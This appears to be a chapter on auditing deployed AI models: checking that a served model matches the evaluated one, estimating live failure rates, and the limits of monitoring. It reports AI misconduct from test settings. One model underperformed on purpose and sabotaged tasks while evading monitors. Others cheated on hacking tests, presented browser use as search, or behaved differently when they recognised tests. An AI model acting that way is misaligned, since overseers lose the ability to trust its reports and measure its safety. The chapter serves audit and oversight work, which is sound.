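The host Replicate already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available under their own hashes. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that linking a deployed system to the tested version is technically possible and that other providers have just not exposed the link. That seems right, but Replicate's customers still can't compute the hash from the answers they receive. The hash prevents confusion between versions, and a false label would be a clear breach of trust, but with the hash alone, customers have to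 assume that Replicate is running the version on the label.

Auditors with access to the servers can use hashes to measure whether files match, with almost no effort. The appliance company could compute hashes of its system prompt, filter settings and folder of manuals on both the private copy and the live website while the auditors watch. Matching hashes would show that these files are the same, without anyone reading a trade secret. This wouldn't check the developer's model, because the company doesn't hold its weights. A mismatch need not matter, since correcting a spelling mistake in one manual changes the hash, just as deleting its safety section would.

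### How many answers it takes

Without access to the files, auditors have to compare how the two systems behave. Suppose a customer asks why a cooker keeps tripping the fuse. The private copy begins with advice to switch off the power in 60% of its replies, while the website does so in 50%. How many times must the auditors ask each system this question before they can expect to detect the difference?

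Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two rates. The usual approximation for the number of samples needed from each system is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In the formula, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the detection probability at 80%. For rates of 60% and 50%, it gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 samples from each system. Smaller changes require many more samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. If the website sends only half of its traffic to the altered model, its overall rate is 55%, and the auditors need about 1,530 samples from each system. If it sends a tenth, they need about 38,000.

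Passing the test does not rule out a small difference between the systems. With 385 samples from each system, the test would miss a difference of two percentage points about nine times in ten. Auditors who report finding no difference should therefore always state how large a difference the test could have detected.

Auditors who ask 25 different questions to gain sensitivity need a single test that combines the evidence from all of them. If they instead tested each question separately at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, they would wrongly find a difference between two identical systems on at least one question about 72% of the time.

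### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, supplied a test for this and framed the problem as it is now studied. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a reference system and from the endpoint being audited, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a model with public weights, run on the auditor's own machine, or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

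The test compares tokens, the words and parts of words that a model produces one at a time. The auditor lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which their tokens match. Suppose two answers from the private copy match at 20 positions on average, two answers from the website also match at 20, but an answer from the copy and one from the website match at only 17. The test statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If the systems were identical, it would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain a value of 6, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the systems probably differ.

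With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) It was much less likely to detect a model stored at 16 bits instead of 32, a mild form of compression. It nearly always detected a swap for a different model, but only about three times in four when both were closely related models in Meta's Llama family. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

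A difference in distribution does not necessarily mean a difference in quality or safety. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found an endpoint that this kind of test flagged every time because the API left out the blank space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

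Their own test needs one API answer per prompt and a copy of the claimed model on the auditor's machine. The local model answers each prompt 100 times, and the auditor scores every answer, including the API's, by how likely its words are under that model. The auditor then finds where the API's score ranks among the 100 local scores. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall at any rank, so over 100 prompts the ranks should spread evenly. A cluster at either end is evidence that the API serves a different model.

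Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection probability over every share of traffic that a provider might divert to a substitute, from none to all. For models quantised to 4 bits, the average was between 39% and 64%, higher in each case than with the test of Gao and colleagues. For hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's restraint, it was 86% or more. The test rarely detected quantisation to 8 bits. For two of the three models, the average was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The test also needs a local copy of the model, so the appliance auditors could use it only if the developer publishes the model's weights.

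### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

A model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and an auditor who can see them learns much more from each reply. In the fuse example, if answer A were a single token, each reply would include its 60% probability. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests as the server handles different batches of work, so the auditor can't just compare two numbers, but averaging a few repetitions is enough.

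Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log probabilities from two periods. They tried it on 290 altered versions of five small open models, with changes as slight as one step of further training. They measured accuracy as the chance that an altered model scores higher for change than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The new test reached 0.915, against 0.670 for the method of Gao and colleagues. A set of algebra questions reached 0.878, but its margin of error overlaps with the new test's, so the new test's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its price. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with algebra questions.

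Limited access is the main weakness. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints for four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

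The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues achieves something similar from the answers alone, using inputs on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. The paper calls these border inputs. A tiny change to the weights can make the model choose the same token every time. Suppose that the original model gives two answers equally often and the altered one always gives the same answer. An auditor who receives ten identical answers can be fairly confident that something has changed, since the original would do that about once in 500 attempts. By comparison, the fuse question needed 385 samples from each system.

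Finding these inputs takes no knowledge of the model. The auditor sends many very short prompts three times each, with the API's randomness setting at its minimum, and keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer. This worked for up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On altered open models the test reached an accuracy of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, and the best rival that sees only answers managed 0.61 at that price. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes at eight. One of these matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which records that the host had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model. That is better evidence than a suspected change with no confirmation, although it is a single case. (Checks that run every hour or every day raise a further problem with false alarms, which a single comparison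 avoids.)

### Which change the auditor wants to find

All these tests react to anything that changes the wording of answers, including the system prompt. Whether that is a fault depends on what the test is for. If the appliance auditors want to know whether the private copy matches the website, an altered system prompt is a difference they want to detect. But if the company wants to know whether a reseller supplies the model it paid for, a prompt the reseller adds will look like a different model.

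When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to unchanged models, the test of Gao and colleagues wrongly reported a substitution 67% of the time, and the rank test did so 53% of the time. They propose a test that offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records its choice 50 times in each of 20 situations. Models acquire stable preferences among such tools in training, and a system prompt seldom changes them. The false-alarm rate fell to 7%, and the test still distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models. Most of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, but the test also distinguished all nine OpenAI models that Wang and colleagues tried. When a model's weights are secret, the developer's official API can supply the reference, so a reseller's customers can use the test. However, the test can't show whether the official API itself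 serves the model that the developer evaluated.

### What matching behaviour cannot establish

Under the condition for testability that Yadav and colleagues set out, auditors cannot establish a model's identity by questioning it, because two different sets of weights could give the same answers to every question. In practice, auditors ask only a few questions, so two models could match on those and still differ on others.

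*Real Money, Fake Models* reports an endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The real GPT-4o-mini scores 14.44% on competition mathematics and the apparent substitute scores 3.33%, but on a set of hard science questions they score 44.61% and 42.93%. An auditor who compared only the science scores would probably have accepted the endpoint.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about safety tests in *Governable Individuals*, a paper on robots that keep learning after delivery. Their set of questions about respecting limits on authority could not distinguish two leading models. The appliance auditors should therefore include questions about gas, water and electricity in the comparison, since matching answers on opening hours and delivery times are weak evidence about dangerous advice. They should also spread the questions over the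 day, in case a different system handles evening traffic.

A determined provider could defeat any of these behavioural tests, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try theirs against a provider that knows the method. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes output-only tests as having limited robustness against realistic substitution, and notes that many stronger methods require access that hosted services don't give. Behavioural tests are well suited to finding accidents and careless changes, but auditors need evidence from the computation itself to detect deliberate deception.

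### Attestation and proofs of inference

When a model picks its words at random, it uses numbers from a generator, and the generator's starting value, or seed, determines all of them. If the provider shares the seed, an auditor with the same weights can repeat the calculation and expect almost exactly the same words. *DiFR* (2025) takes this approach. Each answer becomes much stronger evidence of which model produced it, because many models could give a plausible answer but very few would choose the same word at nearly every step. The auditor needs both the seed and the weights, which an outsider rarely has for a commercial model.

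Hardware attestation relies on the machine that runs the model. Usually, a protected part of its processor computes a hash of the software and weights as they load and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one recorded in the evaluation. Replicate's customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the hardware instead of the host's label, which is an improvement if they doubt the host.

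According to Qin and colleagues, such mechanisms provide proofs of origin, of the integrity of updates and of the state of the machine. These proofs do not show that the model is safe, and the hash is out of date as soon as the provider makes a legitimate update. The hash also covers only what the machine measures. If the appliance company's filter runs on a different server, somebody could switch it off and the model would still pass attestation. The performance comparisons behind the statistical tests above do not include attestation, so they cannot be used to rank its cost or reliability.

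Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and later attaches to an answer a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a customer waiting for an answer. TOPLOC reduces the overhead considerably by using a hash that tolerates small numerical differences, but it still requires the provider's cooperation. An auditor could also reduce the computation by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers, as long as the provider can't tell in advance which answers the auditor will pick.

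| Method | Access needed | Cost | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The served files, or trust in the host's label | Almost nothing | The hashed files are identical |
| Comparison of whole answers | Answers from both systems | Under $1 a test in 2024 | No large difference in wording on these prompts |
| Rank test | Answers, plus the claimed weights on a local machine | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones | Answers are typical of the claimed model |
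| Log probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 a year, hourly | No lasting change since the earlier sample |
| Border inputs | Answers only | $2.20 a year, hourly | No lasting change since the earlier sample |
| Tool choices | Tool use, and a trusted reference | 1,000 calls to each system | The same underlying model, whatever the system prompt |
| Shared seed | The seed and the weights | Repeating the calculation | The claimed weights very probably produced this answer |
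| Hardware attestation | Suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation | Not part of these comparisons | The machine loaded the stated software and weights |
| Cryptographic proof | The provider's cooperation | Minutes for a proof in zkLLM | The committed weights produced this answer |

In the last two rows, a match connects the served model to a hash or a commitment. It completes the chain of custody only if the evaluator published the same hash or commitment with the safety results. Based on the table of what providers disclose, this step seems to be the one to fix first, since publishing a hash takes far less work than proving a computation.

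### Permission to test

A provider's terms may forbid even the methods that need only an ordinary account. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in some way. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building or supporting competing products, which could plausibly cover a published comparison. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". The six include the four providers with the highest disclosure scores, so the companies that disclose the most also reserve the power to stop others from checking what they disclose.

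These clauses don't forbid every audit, and a provider may never enforce them against a researcher. But in July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports that Abraham and Bucknall cite. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic. Still, a cautious university lawyer might advise against a study that depends on the provider's goodwill.

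Abraham and Bucknall propose which updates should trigger disclosure. They also recommend a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect outsiders who benchmark in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest that those it protects might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. A strict reading of the commercial condition would exclude the appliance company's auditors, because they charge a fee. Notice after a test gives the provider a fair chance to correct mistakes, but the provider could prepare for the test if it were notified beforehand.

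Brundage and colleagues also call for safe harbours, limited in scope and available only to auditors who follow established good practice. That condition suits their plan better because they expect both for-profit firms and non-profits to carry out audits. They add that the protection should not leave a gap in liability, which is a reasonable concern if a careless test could damage a live service or expose customers' data.

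When the appliance company next renews its licence, it can, as a paying customer, ask for a fixed snapshot, a hash of the evaluated weights, and written permission for its auditors to query the model and publish their findings. It doesn't have to wait for a new law to do this. If the developer refuses any of these requests, the auditors can report the refusal and the assumption they have to make as a result.

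## Measuring a property in real use

Even if the developer agrees to all three requests and the auditors establish that the website serves the assistant they tested, they know only how it answers their own questions. The company's claim is about customers' conversations, where the failure rate is still an assumed property. To measure it, the auditors have to define a failure, grade a random sample of live conversations, correct for grading errors, and report the rate with an uncertainty interval.

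The definition has to settle cases that the manual leaves open, such as whether an answer about moving a gas cooker contradicts the manual if it omits closing the valve. Before the audit begins, two engineers can separately grade the same 200 conversations, and the auditors can clarify the definition wherever the engineers disagree. The auditors also have to decide whether to count unsafe answers or unsafe conversations. If each answer has a 0.3% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, and a conversation contains five answers, about 1.5% of conversations contain unsafe advice. A company could therefore exceed a limit set per conversation but appear to meet it by reporting the rate per answer.

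The auditors should draw the sample themselves, after the month has ended, from a numbered list of every conversation on the website and in the app. They can use conversations that led to complaints to find faults, but not to estimate how common those faults are, because most customers who receive bad advice never complain.

### A clean sample of 300

Suppose the engineers grade 300 conversations and find no unsafe advice. The true rate of unsafe advice may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 0.99%. Statisticians often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper bound at roughly 3/*n*.

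So 300 conversations without a failure are just enough to support the company's claim. One failure among them would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the auditors would need about 470 conversations in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. These bounds are one-sided, which suits a claim of "at most". The two-sided method from the earlier examples would give an upper end of 1.2% for the sample without failures.

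If the auditors need a single estimate, zero is a poor choice because they can't divide another rate by it to compare the two. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1) for *K* failures in *N* conversations. For the clean sample, this gives 0.17%. This is a sixth of the upper bound, so a company that publishes only the estimate makes 300 conversations look like much stronger evidence than they are.

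The bound also applies only to the kind of conversation in the sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model could cheat on very hard hacking problems by attacking planted targets. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated this way in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere, because the test covers two planted services in one unusual setting. More runs of the same test would lower the bound only for that setting.

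### From test questions to customers' questions

Sometimes auditors have a large test set but few live conversations. They can still estimate the live rate if they know what customers ask about. Suppose the appliance company has begun to sell blood-pressure monitors, and 10% of the test questions are medical. The assistant gives unsafe advice on 5% of the medical questions and 0.5% of the others, so its overall rate on the test set is

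0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.95%

The claim appears to hold. But the monitors sell well, and 30% of customers' questions turn out to be medical. With the live shares as weights, the rate is

0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 1.85%

The assistant is the same in both calculations. The claim fails once medical questions exceed about 11% of the total, so the original pass depended on a share that nobody had measured.

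Reweighting also widens the margin of error. If the test set contained 4,000 questions, only 400 were medical, and the result depends heavily on those 400. The 95% range is about 1.2% to 2.5%, more than twice as wide as the range for the unweighted figure. If the auditors had split the 4,000 evenly between medical and other questions, the range would have been about 1.5% to 2.2%. Testing the dangerous topics more heavily than customers ask about them therefore gives a more precise estimate, provided that the auditors correct the imbalance with weights afterwards.

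The method assumes that medical test questions are as hard as the medical questions customers ask. Developers often make test questions harder on purpose, and knowing the share of each topic cannot correct for the difference in difficulty. OpenAI, for example, builds its main safety benchmarks from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and states that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

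### A judge model that makes mistakes

Engineers can grade a few thousand conversations, but a company with millions will use a judge model, an AI model that grades another system's outputs. Auditors need to know the judge model's sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe conversations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of safe ones it passes.

Suppose the judge flags 2.5% of live conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The flags include real failures and false alarms, so the flagged rate *q* depends on the true rate *p* as follows:

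*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the assistant, this is (0.025 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.015/0.79, or about 1.9%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the judge's specificity. This judge would flag 1% of a perfectly safe assistant's conversations. Suppose the auditors estimated its specificity from 1,000 safe conversations, of which it wrongly flagged 10. The 95% range for its false-alarm rate is then roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. As the false-alarm rate rises across that range, the corrected rate of unsafe advice falls from about 2.5% to 0.9%, so a thousand graded examples are too few to decide whether the company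 meets its limit. If the formula gives a negative number, the judge probably makes fewer false alarms on live conversations than on the graded examples.

A better design uses the judge to help choose which conversations the engineers grade. Out of 10,000 conversations, the judge flags 250. The engineers regrade all 250 and find 152 that are unsafe. They also grade a random 2,000 of the 9,750 that the judge passed and find 8 more, which scales up to 39. The estimated total is 191, or 1.9%, with a range of about 1.5% to 2.3%. The company's claim is false, and the engineers had to read only 2,250 conversations instead of 10,000 to establish this. The auditors still rely on the engineers' grades, but they don't have to assume that the judge is as accurate on live conversations as on the examples, or that its accuracy will stay the same next month, because they measure its mistakes on the conversations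 being audited.

### Privacy and missing conversations

The company refused to hand over its log because the messages are private. Besides letting the auditors grade the sample on its premises, it could remove names and addresses first or limit the sample to customers who agree. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically, and published only totals. They also excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and they state that their rates describe this filtered sample.

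Customers who refuse may ask about different things from those who agree. The auditors can calculate how much this could matter. If 60% of conversations come from customers who agree and 0.6% of those are unsafe, the overall rate exceeds 1% only if more than 1.6% of the remaining conversations are unsafe. Comparing the products that the two groups own would help the auditors judge whether that is likely.

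Removing details can also hide the failure. An engineer can't tell whether advice about an induction hob was dangerous if the software deleted the customer's mention of a pacemaker because it was medical information.

### Failures too rare to sample

Random sampling is of little use for very rare failures, such as an assistant telling one customer in ten million to look for a gas leak with a lit match. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its experiments could measure.

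Auditors can measure rarer failures by sampling more heavily where they expect danger. They might grade every conversation that mentions a smell of gas and a small random share of the rest, then weight the results as before. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future versions of their method, but it works only if the auditors guess correctly where the danger lies. To find failures that nobody has thought of, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes using reasoning models to search users' responses for signs that an answer went wrong. This can reveal a new kind of failure, but it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs. For the gas leak, the auditors should also try to provoke the bad answer and report what they find separately from the 1% claim.

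### Replaying real conversations

Live sampling detects bad advice only after customers have received it. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast a new model's rate of misbehaviour before release. They took real conversations with an existing model, removed its last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and graded the replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts had been.

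Across about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series, half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. Where a rate changed by at least that factor between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In categories that also had a set of OpenAI's usual hard prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the hard prompts were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues attribute this to many rates having stayed similar and to a fixed bias in their method that mainly affected those rates.

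The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond, and few came from changes in what users asked. An auditor replaying conversations should therefore spend more effort on reproducing the tools than on choosing which month of traffic to replay. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after Williams and colleagues gave the imitator the original conversation, the code and past tool responses.

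OpenAI graded its own models with its own graders, and outsiders can't repeat the main comparison without its private data. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but doing so raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. The appliance auditors have to distinguish 0.8% from 1.2%, so they need customers' real conversations.

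### Models that recognise a test

Conversations from real use are also harder for a model to identify as a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If the assistant is more careful when it recognises a test, tests will underestimate how often it gives unsafe advice in real use.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to sort conversations into tests and real use. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that somebody was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming" (any reasoning about graders or oversight).

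| Measure | In conventional tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The copy labels the conversation a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The copy labelled replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, almost the same rate as for real ones. It seems to have identified the conventional tests mainly by formats such as exam-style questions. This gives the appliance auditors a reason to write test questions the way customers type them, such as "cooker beeping help", rather than in tidy, complete sentences.

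*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Developers' system cards mostly report how often models say so, which can be misleading. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, the model made such remarks about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and a change in their phrasing than to a change in how the model reasons about tests. The model's internal activity showed signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, whether or not it said so.

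A low count of remarks about being tested is weak evidence that a model has not noticed the test. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported an improvement on this count, but other analysis suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic describes test awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". The independent paper *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of such remarks in its own tests, but adds that models probably recognise some tests without revealing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. A separate marker records when it recognises one, so researchers could use the model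 to check whether their methods detect silent awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that disagree about whether recognising a test changes what models do. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on one safety test, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour less frequent. In another experiment, models trained on documents describing how evaluations work scored as safer without any remark about a test. The effect probably varies with the model and the task, so auditors can't apply a correction factor from another study.

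A measurement can still be valid when a model appears to recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that if the task itself makes a model suspect a test, it will also do so in real use, so the test still represents that use. For example, many of the 5% of real conversations that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests seem to be users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

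The appliance auditors can avoid most of the problem by comparing test results directly with results from live use. Suppose the test set, weighted to match live traffic, gives a rate of 0.6%, while a sample of live conversations scored by the same graders gives 1.1%. If the difference is larger than sampling error allows, the tests understate the rate. The system might be recognizing the tests, or customers might phrase their questions less clearly than the test writers do. In either case, the auditors should report the live figure.

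### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Several of these measurements and many tests for deception depend on a model's chain of thought. When an auditor reads it for signs of bad intent, its accuracy as a record of the model's reasoning can be either assumed or measured.

Anthropic states that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflects its later behaviour well. OpenAI reports a decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which can control its reasoning text better and includes less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide, so they show what Astra can do but give little evidence of how often it does so unprompted. An auditor who applied an accuracy figure from Sol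 to Astra would still be making an assumption that OpenAI's own tests contradict.

Auditors can measure the accuracy of the reader of the reasoning in the same way as a judge's. They create runs with known misbehaviour, mix them with ordinary runs, and count how many of the misbehaving runs the reader catches and how many false alarms it raises. They then put both figures into the correction formula. Instructed misbehaviour may be easier or harder to spot than spontaneous misbehaviour, so the auditors should state which kind they used.

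It's also worth checking whether seeing the model's reasoning helps graders. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations, forecasts of misaligned behaviour were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, a difference that could easily be chance. Graders can nearly always identify unsafe advice about cookers from the answer alone.

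### When the instrument is broken

The correction formula works for a judge that makes mistakes at a steady rate, but not when a bug stops the instrument from measuring what its operators think it measures. In *Auditing the Audit*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the bugs in their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two small open models.

Li and colleagues checked whether each benchmark responds to the right things. The score should stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and on most benchmarks it should change when the feature being measured changes. They sort the problems they found into five classes.

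| Class of fault | What happened | How the result misled |
|---|---|---|
| The edit never reached the scorer | One kind of rewording changed none of the questions the scorer read on two benchmarks | Scores looked perfectly stable |
| The software could not read the answers | It could interpret only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | A change in answer style looked like a change in truthfulness |
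| The scorer did not follow the benchmark's rules | It counted the stereotyped sentence as correct | A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness and meant the opposite |
| The error bars ignored pairing | The calculation treated each original question and its reworded version as unrelated | The margin of error was unreliable |
| The benchmark works the other way round | A fair model should not react when a person's group changes | No reaction could mean a fair model or a broken test |

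Li and colleagues introduced another scoring bug while fixing an earlier one. The scorer looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common category every time, and the measured effect of rewording became exactly zero. They noticed the bug only when they inspected the raw probabilities.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark reached the paper's "confirmatory" status. None could have, because two of the six checks were only proposals. Of the ten, three were ineligible, three relied on a scorer that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two passed every check in force. The paper is evidence that such bugs occur and can yield publishable numbers, but it doesn't show how common they are, because it covers only one team's code.

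Large developers make such mistakes too. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the questions with the wrong configuration.

Li and colleagues want every audit that serves as evidence for regulators to include a history of its bugs, listing the wrong number each bug produced and how much the fix changed it. The appliance auditors can do that, and they can also add conversations with known faults to the grading queue. If the judge reads only the first thousand words of each conversation, it will miss every planted fault near the end. They should also count how often the judge returns output the software can't interpret, and make sure the software doesn't record those cases as safe.

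### Monitoring in practice

Few organisations have all this in place. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers and sorts such monitoring into six categories. The examples below are for the appliance assistant.

| Category | NIST's question | Example |
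|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of conversations that contradict the manual |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often the phone app fails to load an answer |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand the warnings |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether text hidden in a manual can alter answers |
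| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the company keeps the records the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether accidents in the home become more common |

The 1% claim covers only part of the first row. An assistant could meet it even if customers misread the warnings, so the auditors should say which categories they left out.

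Rao and colleagues record practical barriers that explain much of the gap between the method above and common practice. Graders often have no trusted set of correct answers like the appliance company's manuals, or get one late and at great expense. Logs are scattered across the components of a distributed system. Privacy rules limit who may read conversations, and qualified staff are hard to hire. People tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which biases the feedback. Some workshop participants didn't know what should happen once a monitor finds an anomaly, and one complained that people ignore the uncertainty of monitoring results.

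Rao and colleagues collected opinions but did not measure how often each barrier stops anyone, so a company can't use their list to decide which one to tackle first. The list does suggest that cost and access are as much of an obstacle as statistics. For the appliance company, the easiest remedy is to agree before the audit who may read what, and what result would lead to a repair.

### Measurements that change what they measure

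*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, argues that even well-funded, bug-free tests of AI aren't independent of the systems they assess. Developers compete on published scores and train their models to raise them, so the scores gradually stop tracking safety. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Gasser and colleagues think AI makes the problem worse because a model can adapt to a test during training without anyone deciding to cheat. At Volkswagen, by contrast, engineers had to write the software that detected an emissions test.

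They argue that replacing a test that no longer works with a better one helps only temporarily. They want independent reviewers to check regularly whether each measure still tracks what it should. They also propose using several measures that limit one another instead of a single score, and adding a sunset clause to every major evaluation framework. They would rather specify how people make decisions about safety than set target numbers in advance.

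Models can adapt to the evaluations used to test them. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI disclosed that parts of several benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data. But the paper overstates the problem in claiming that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. A test can shape a model only if its questions or results get back into training. OpenAI wrote several of its tests for Astra after training had finished, so Astra could not have learned from those tests, though later models might. Reusing the same tests year after year is riskier. The paper also supports its claim that decay is inevitable only with examples, and does not measure how fast it happens.

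Sampling from real use only partly prevents gaming. An assistant that adapts to a random sample of customers' conversations has to give customers better answers, or at least answers that graders prefer, so the graders can still be gamed. If the company tunes the assistant against the judge model, for example, the assistant might learn to paste the manual's whole safety section under every reply. That text would contradict nothing, but no customer would read it. Engineers who grade some conversations without seeing the judge's verdict could notice the problem, and a second measure, such as whether customers can repeat the warning afterwards, would expose it.

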